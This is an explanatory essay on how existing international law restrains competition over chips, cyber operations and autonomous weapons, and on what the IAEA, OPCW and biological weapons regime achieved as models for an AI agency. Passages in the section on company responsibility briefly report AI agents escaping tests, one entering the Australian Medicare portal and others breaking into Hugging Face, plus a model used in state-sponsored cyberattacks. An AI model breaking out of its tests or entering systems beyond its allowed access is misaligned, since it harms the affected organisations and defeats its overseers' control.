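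It is too early to judge the claim that a state may attack to stop a rival from getting a dangerous technology, because its effect depends on whether other governments start making it too. It is also unclear whether the rule against taking territory by force will hold. The rule could survive Russia's annexations if most states refuse to recognise them for decades, as many Western governments did with the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. But if states recognise them in exchange for peace or cheap oil, governments elsewhere may conclude that they too could win recognition for conquered territory by holding it long enough.

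## Does existing law restrain competition over chips, cyber operations and weapons?

Some international rules already apply to the competition over AI. World Trade Organization (WTO) law covers the sale of chips, UN members have agreed on norms for cyber operations, and the laws of war cover weapons that pick their own targets. Governments didn't write these rules to slow down AI, but the rules give some idea of how the United States, China and Russia behave when law conflicts with something they badly want.

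### The security exception in trade law

WTO members generally may not ban exports to one another or treat one member worse than the rest. American limits on selling advanced chips to China seem to do both. The United States defends them with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and other military supplies, or be taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

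The words "which it considers" seem to let each government judge its own case. The first WTO panel to rule on this heard a complaint from Ukraine. In 2016 Russia began requiring Ukrainian freight bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter its territory from Belarus, and banned some goods from crossing at all. Russia argued that it alone could decide what its security required. The United States, a third party in the case, also thought the panel had no power to review that decision.

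In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that each state decides for itself whether the security exception applies. The panel held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, and defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. During an emergency, a government may largely choose its own security interests and how to protect them, but it must act in good faith and its measures must have a plausible connection with the emergency. Russia still won the case because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

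The panel also consulted the 1947 negotiating records, in which an American delegate warned against an exception so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial protection. He also assured Australia that a member hurt by a security measure could still seek redress. Seventy years later, the United States argued that no panel could examine such a measure.

The ruling soon caused trouble for the United States, which had called its 2018 tariffs on imported steel and aluminium a security measure. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the US government argued that an "emergency" could include unexpected problems in commercial relations. Third World Network reports that in December 2022, panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye found no emergency that would justify the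 tariffs.

### A court without judges

The United States kept its tariffs by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three to hear an appeal. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. While an appeal is pending, the WTO can't adopt the panel's report or authorise the winner to retaliate. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that the American appeals therefore put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely.

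Other governments can use the same tactic. In 2023 China lost a case over the tariffs it had imposed in response to the American ones, and it also appealed. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes the ruling as the first American win in the series of cases. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, and China complained that the appeal was going to a body that did not function (EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)).

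On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body for the 102nd time. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States replied that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted. The United States said it had listed 56 examples. Some of them may be fair, but a government that objects to a court's rulings could try to change the rules without leaving the court empty.

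Some WTO members, including China and the EU, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration instead. Panels can also still help when both sides want to settle. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay adopting a report on electric cars while they look for a solution. But the United States hasn't joined the arbitration arrangement, so a country that wins a case against it may be unable to enforce the ruling.

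### Chips and minerals

China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, arguing among other things that they broke the GATT's rules on export restrictions and equal treatment. The United States replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). When the American ambassador to the WTO let Taiwan join the consultations, she wrote that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve national security issues (Pagán (2023)).

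The case has made little progress since. The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the case as pending and shows nothing after two letters from February 2023.

China might not win a legal challenge to US chip export controls. The United States could defend them by pointing to heightened tension with China, or by arguing that the chips indirectly supply the Chinese military. The second argument is easier to make about chips sold to a weapons laboratory than about chips sold to a company that runs a shopping chatbot, although both can use the same chips.

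The American controls became much broader on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips in other countries took effect. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of the year (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

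- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power.
- Chips already in a foreign data centre can also need a new authorisation if the owner starts renting them to such companies.
- Exporters need licences for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

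The limit on computing power equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 750 of them about seven and a half months. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licences for the five countries if they meet the rule's reporting requirements.

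Brazil might in theory have a stronger complaint than China, because it has no obvious security emergency with the United States. The United States could answer that the controls respond to China and that Brazil is a route for smuggling. Brazil is already challenging American tariffs at the WTO, but the United States objected to its first panel request in November and could appeal any defeat.

China reportedly objected that the new rule broke understandings between Trump and Xi. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China was responding as if to a broken bargain, and it had good reason to expect more from bargaining than from the WTO.

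China's main leverage is minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In October 2025 it announced rules for foreign producers that use Chinese rare earths, copying the way American chip controls apply to companies abroad (The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026)).

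China's minerals ban singled out one WTO member, so China would probably need the security exception to defend it. That gives China a reason not to argue too strongly for a narrow reading of the exception in its chip case.

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in October 2025, and China suspended the ban the next month. On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures over chips, China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on exports to American military users remains. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that licensing requirements also continue for everyone else (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

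Each government held back because the other could hurt it, and no WTO ruling required either to do so. Trade law has worked better on minerals before. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against China's limits on rare earth exports, and China abolished its quotas a few months later. Exporters had not been filling those quotas, so China gave up little by complying. Still, China changed its policy after losing in a working court, while the winners of the 2022 steel cases got no such change.

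### Eleven norms for cyber operations

A group of experts from 20 governments, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones, agreed on eleven norms for cyber operations in 2015. The UN General Assembly endorsed them without a vote that December. In short, states should:

1. cooperate to make information technology safer and more stable;
2. consider all the relevant evidence before blaming anyone for an incident;
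3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
4. share information and help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
6. not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if it asks;
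9. protect supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious software;
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
11. not attack other countries' cyber emergency teams, or use their own to attack others.

These norms are voluntary. The UN Charter's ban on force also applies online, but most cyber operations do far less damage than a bomb. Spying on another government is not clearly illegal, and the norms don't forbid it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. China denied involvement, and even if Anthropic was right, Beijing could have argued that the attacks were ordinary espionage.

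On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread around the world and cost companies roughly $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks. American officials have also accused Chinese hackers of hiding inside American energy and water networks to be able to disrupt them in a war.

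After the US raid on Caracas in January 2026, Trump said American "expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights. If he meant a cyber operation, it would be hard to reconcile with the norm on critical infrastructure, particularly since the raid itself was probably unlawful.

A state hit by a cyberattack has few places to take a complaint. It can go to the International Court of Justice only if the accused state has consented, and it may have to reveal how its spies identified the attacker. Governments usually accuse the attacker publicly instead, then charge individual hackers or impose sanctions. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya eight months after the attack, and the EU imposed its first cyber sanctions only in 2020. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran within two months of a 2022 attack on its government services.

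The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body on cyber security, began work in 2026. It replaced a series of temporary groups and is open to every UN member. States can use it to discuss threats, help one another build defences and further develop norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. They also keep a directory of officials to call in an emergency. But the Global Mechanism makes decisions by consensus and can't investigate an attack or rule on who was responsible.

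Accused governments mostly deny involvement and rarely claim a right to damage other countries' power grids. By the three tests of erosion, their denials suggest they still accept the norm, though the penalties for breaking it are weak.

A narrower promise is a better test of whether such rules change conduct. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security company FireEye later found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. American pressure and changes inside the Chinese military may therefore explain much of the decline. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

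### When a company does the damage

Most of these rules apply to attacks for which a state is responsible. A state is usually responsible for a company's actions only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. No one has shown that the US government told OpenAI's agent to enter the Australian Medicare portal, so Australia would struggle to hold the United States responsible for the intrusion.

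A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm from its territory. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice decided in the *Corfu Channel* case that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, whoever had laid them. States must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The Court ordered Albania to pay compensation, which it refused to do until the 1990s.

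The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is closer to the AI case because it involved a private company. Fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State. A tribunal awarded damages in 1938, and in 1941 it held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set rules for running the plant. The tribunal required serious harm and convincing evidence. Canada had agreed to arbitrate, which the United States might well refuse to do over AI.

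Under the duty that lawyers call due diligence, a government must take reasonable steps against harm that it knows about or should expect, but it doesn't have to prevent every accident. Before July 2026, the US government could plausibly have said that it didn't expect AI agents to break out of tests. That defense became much weaker after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a country harmed by a later escape would have a better case.

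Australia might still lose. Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan say it is, while the United States and Israel have expressed doubts. The UN norm on territory only sets out what states "should" do, and it covers "internationally wrongful acts", which on a strict reading only states can commit. A court might also decide that reading some non-public files did too little harm. At a minimum, a state that learns that a company on its territory is attacking another country should investigate and try to stop the attack. That duty would be more useful to Australia if governments agreed that it also requires them to hand over the company's records.

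### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the laws of war already apply to them. Whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These rules are hard to follow if the person who launches the weapon doesn't know what it will hit or when.

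The law is also hard to enforce. A 1977 treaty requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, but each government does its own checks and rarely publishes them. The International Criminal Court can try a commander who deliberately attacks civilians, but if a machine chose the target, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that anyone meant to hit civilians. Outsiders often can't establish how much a human was involved in a strike, so it is hard to know whether existing law has made armies more careful with autonomous weapons.

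States have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. A formal group of government experts started work in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles by 2019, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At the convention's 2021 review conference, the parties couldn't agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts reached consensus on some elements before the next review conference, but only by leaving that question open.

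The 2026 UN conference on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, ended without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on one, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

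The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres had wanted governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2026.

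The major powers object for different reasons and to different degrees:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules, though its own military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force |
| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient |
| China | Supports a ban in principle, but defines the banned weapons very narrowly |
| India | Considers a binding treaty premature |
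| Israel | Opposes binding rules |
| Britain | Has long argued that existing law is enough |
| France and Germany | Would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate others |

China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed in 2018 would make the ban very narrow. A weapon would be banned only if it was lethal, acted without any human involvement, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and evolved by itself, so a drone with an off switch would not be covered.

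The United States is also less consistent than its refusal suggests. The day before the Geneva talks ended, Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. The United States may sincerely want human control while refusing to let anyone else define it or judge whether its weapons comply.

### What the consensus rule does

Any party to the weapons convention can block a decision. If each of the 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that none would block it would be about 28 per cent. In reality states influence one another, but the rule still gives the most reluctant government great power. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Supporters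 and opponents of a treaty could agree on little more than a text that left the agreement's legal status open.

The parties have agreed on limits by consensus before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. Armies valued other weapons more, so these lasers were fairly easy to give up. Autonomous drones are much harder to give up because they already help armies fight when the enemy jams their radio signals.

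The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they pass by majority vote, so the votes show how many governments would support rules if nobody had a veto. The first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Later ones passed by 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, while the United States supported the first and opposed the third. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee to call for negotiations.

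Support has fallen at a separate series of summits on military AI, whose declarations are also non-binding. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The United States and China both declined. No state has a veto at these summits, but the most important states may still decline to sign, even when signing creates no legal duty.

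Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate through the General Assembly. States took the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, to the Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013. The Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

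## What the IAEA and similar bodies achieved

International inspectors check compliance with the rules on nuclear and chemical weapons, but not with those on chips, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. The IAEA has been good at monitoring the nuclear material that states declare and worse at finding what they hide, and it has never been able to make a government admit inspectors if that government was determined to keep them out. An AI agency would probably have to do all three.

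### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards work a little like a tax audit. The state reports what it has, and the IAEA checks:

1. A state signs a safeguards agreement, then declares its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it.
2. The operators keep accounts of material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the government sends these to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors visit, compare the accounts with the operators' records, count items and measure samples.
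4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container.
5. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with satellite images and other information, and ask the government to explain anything that doesn't fit.
6. If the explanation fails, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries. The Board can find by vote that the state has broken its agreement, and no country has a veto.
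7. The Board reports the breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The accounting is simple in principle. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should end with 110 kg. If the inspectors find 108 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes, a measurement may be wrong, or someone may have taken it.

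Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that 13 of the Board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the other 22 members are elected for two years. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help to a country and recommend that the General Conference, where all members meet, suspend the country's privileges. Only the Security Council or individual governments can impose serious penalties. The IAEA can still hold states to their agreements, demand information, inspect and rule on breaches, which are four of the five things that make an institution empowered.

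The IAEA has a small staff of roughly 2,500, perhaps 300 of them inspectors. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that goes to safeguards. The IAEA says its staff checked more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2025 they made nearly 3,000 verification visits and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

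### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors can't trace every missing gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the official definition, which is roughly the amount of material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount, which is 8 kg for plutonium, allows for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the threshold leaves little margin for a more skilful bomb-maker, who might need less.

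The time limits depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. Highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, would take only weeks. Low-enriched reactor fuel would need more enrichment first.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
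| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The IAEA needs to check a store of highly enriched uranium about once a month, while a yearly check may be acceptable for fresh reactor fuel. It can allow longer gaps between checks in countries where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

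Accounting becomes much less reliable at big plants. The largest plants that extract plutonium from used fuel can handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could remove enough for a bomb without the accounts revealing it. Inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and a regular presence in the plant.

### Powers that grew after a failure

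The IAEA began in 1957 with much weaker powers than it has now. It could check only material it had supplied or that states asked it to check. Its first safeguards rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Even these rules were controversial. The Soviet Union opposed safeguards until 1963, and India saw them as a way for rich countries to control poor ones.

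The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, changed the IAEA's job by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA agreed a standard text for these safeguards agreements in 1971. The agreements covered hidden material in principle, but inspectors went to agreed points in declared facilities and checked what the government had told them about.

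Routine inspections could miss a weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, during the 1980s. Over the same period, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the centre that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them far wider access.

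The Board responded quickly by the standards of international organisations. In 1992 it reaffirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and the agency began using more intelligence from member states. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing ones. States that do so must declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs from walls and floors, where a single uranium particle can reveal enrichment from years earlier.

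States don't have to accept the protocol, so the IAEA knows much more about some countries than about others. For 2025 it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating another 63 that had the protocol in force, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that for 32 other states it could confirm only that declared material was in peaceful use. An AI agency without a similar power to look for undeclared sites would have the same problem the IAEA had in Iraq, where inspectors checked what the government had declared and missed what it hadn't.

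### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the best example of the IAEA's success, though the agency didn't persuade the country to disarm. The apartheid government secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk admitted to the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared years of production records with the uranium that remained, interviewed staff and visited the former weapons sites. They eventually concluded that South Africa's account was consistent with the evidence.

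The work was difficult because a small error in old records could have hidden enough uranium for a bomb. But the government wanted the inspectors to succeed, because its enemies would have less reason to fear it if they believed the bombs were gone.

North Korea, which did not want the inspectors to succeed, joined the NPT in 1985 but let them in only in 1992. It said it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs pointed to hidden waste stores. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993. MIRI's draft treaty cites this demand as a precedent for acting on intelligence from member states.

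North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider. A deal with the United States in 1994 kept North Korea in the treaty and froze its plutonium production while inspectors watched. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009.

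The IAEA's detection work was impressive, but it did not ultimately stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Security Council members knew that North Korea was cheating, but none was willing to risk a war to stop it, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse under sanctions. The freeze did delay the bomb for some years. Governments could similarly decide that acting on an AI agency's findings would be too dangerous, even if its technical work were excellent.

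### Iran before the strikes

An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002. IAEA inspectors then established much of what Iran had been doing. The agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following year. The Council imposed several rounds of sanctions.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA's reports showed that Iran was complying, but this did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and from 2021 it gave inspectors less access.

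The IAEA also spent years asking Iran to explain man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared sites, but the questions remained open. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in.

Iran had also just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June but had to cancel. They still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

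### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. In February 2026 the Iranian government wrote that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). A second war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* that nuclear facilities were again among the targets. The IAEA then stopped its verification work in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group.

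France, Germany, Britain and the United States introduced another resolution at the Board in June 2026 (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)), but inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said they would stay out until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. He suspected that the inspections were meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). By then Iran was again allowing visits to its undamaged power station at Bushehr, the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

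The most serious gap concerns Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month, and reminded Iran of this after the first strikes (IAEA 2025). By late November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

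Nobody outside Iran can say whether the material is buried, moved or intact. Lack of access does not prove that Iran has diverted it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025.

Supporters of deterrence can point out that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, which two decades of resolutions had failed to shut down. But the strikes also ended the monitoring that other governments relied on to know how much uranium Iran had and where it was. A government worried about a rival's AI project would face the same trade-off. If it destroyed a data centre, it might lose its best way of learning what the survivors did next.

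Iran's suspicion of the inspectors is self-serving, but an AI agency would have to take such concerns seriously, because a map of a country's data centres, with details of their power and cooling, would help saboteurs as well as inspectors.

### Judging the record

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a June 2023 article for the London research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis called the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the 1980s. They also said the agency had helped to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea, including "thus far in Iran". Later events have weakened the judgment about Iran. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued at about the same time as the article that the IAEA model had already failed.

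Watson's judgment is too harsh if it counts any state getting the bomb as failure. It is hard to establish statistically whether the NPT itself slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but inspectors certainly made it harder for a state to take plutonium from a power station unnoticed. The states that cheated had to build secret plants, which takes longer and gives spies and defectors more to find.

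The IAEA's weakness is that it often needed outsiders to uncover secret programmes. Iraq's programme came to light after its army was defeated, and exiles revealed Iran's. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 before the IAEA knew it existed. An AI inspectorate would probably depend just as much on intelligence agencies, which belong to governments with their own interests.

### Chemical weapons

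The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty that came into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA, but its rules are fairer in that no member, however powerful, may keep chemical weapons.

The OPCW's greatest achievement is the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States, and inspectors watched the work in both countries. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, though the treaty's final deadline was 2012. The delays were mostly due to cost and safety, and inspectors could see that the work was continuing. This is one of the few cases in which great powers let an international body check that they were giving up weapons.

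By the 1990s, however, both countries had little need for nerve gas. They had nuclear weapons, and chemical weapons were dangerous to store and awkward to use. The treaty required them to give up a significant amount of money and secrecy but little military power. A limit on frontier AI would require a larger sacrifice.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the mandate of the joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government.

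The OPCW's members found a partial way around the Security Council veto. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These penalties were small compared with the crime, but they show that an agency whose members decide by majority can name a culprit when the Security Council is deadlocked. This power would be useful for an AI agency to have from the start.

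Unlike the IAEA, the OPCW also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state is allowed to hide unrelated secrets from the inspectors, and it can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

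No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A member that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. Members have preferred to ask questions quietly, even about Russia, which Britain accused of using a banned nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The power to demand an inspection may deter some cheating even if unused, but nobody can be confident that it would work.

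### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons, so its central rule is about as strong as that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it has no inspectors and only a tiny support staff. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

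The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it almost at once. Its secret programme to develop anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

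Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme but could not prove it. They learned how large it was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, nearly twenty years after it began to expand.

States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues note that the US government feared for companies' trade secrets. It also thought inspectors would miss real cheats, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment and a cheat can destroy the evidence in hours. Both objections had some merit, and AI developers could raise them too. But without inspections, nobody can show that a suspected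 state is innocent, either.

| Regime | Can it bind states? | Can it demand information? | Can it inspect? | Can it rule on breaches? | Can it bring about penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes, through each state's agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a vote of the Board | Minor ones itself; others through the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, including challenge inspections that nobody has used | Yes | It can suspend members' rights; others through the Security Council |
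| Biological weapons | Yes | No, members report on their own activities | No | No | Only through the Security Council |

### What made inspection possible

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, and the plants that make them are large and leave physical traces. Biological weapons are at the other extreme, because a cheat can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Chemical weapons lie between the two. Many of their ingredients also go into pesticides or plastics, yet inspection has worked reasonably well, so it can work even when the material is less rare than plutonium.

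The IAEA also offered help with reactors, cancer treatment and crop science to countries that accepted safeguards. In *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich describes an agency whose two tasks, spreading nuclear technology and controlling it, depended on each other from the beginning. Many developing countries cared more about getting the technology than about controlling it. Harry Law and Lewis Ho study this dual mission for lessons about AI.

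Roehrlich's history helps explain why India and others tolerated inspectors they had distrusted. But the promise of technology matters most to countries that lack it, so it would give Kenya a good reason to join an AI agency and the United States or China hardly any. Spreading the technology can also undermine the attempt to control it. In its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

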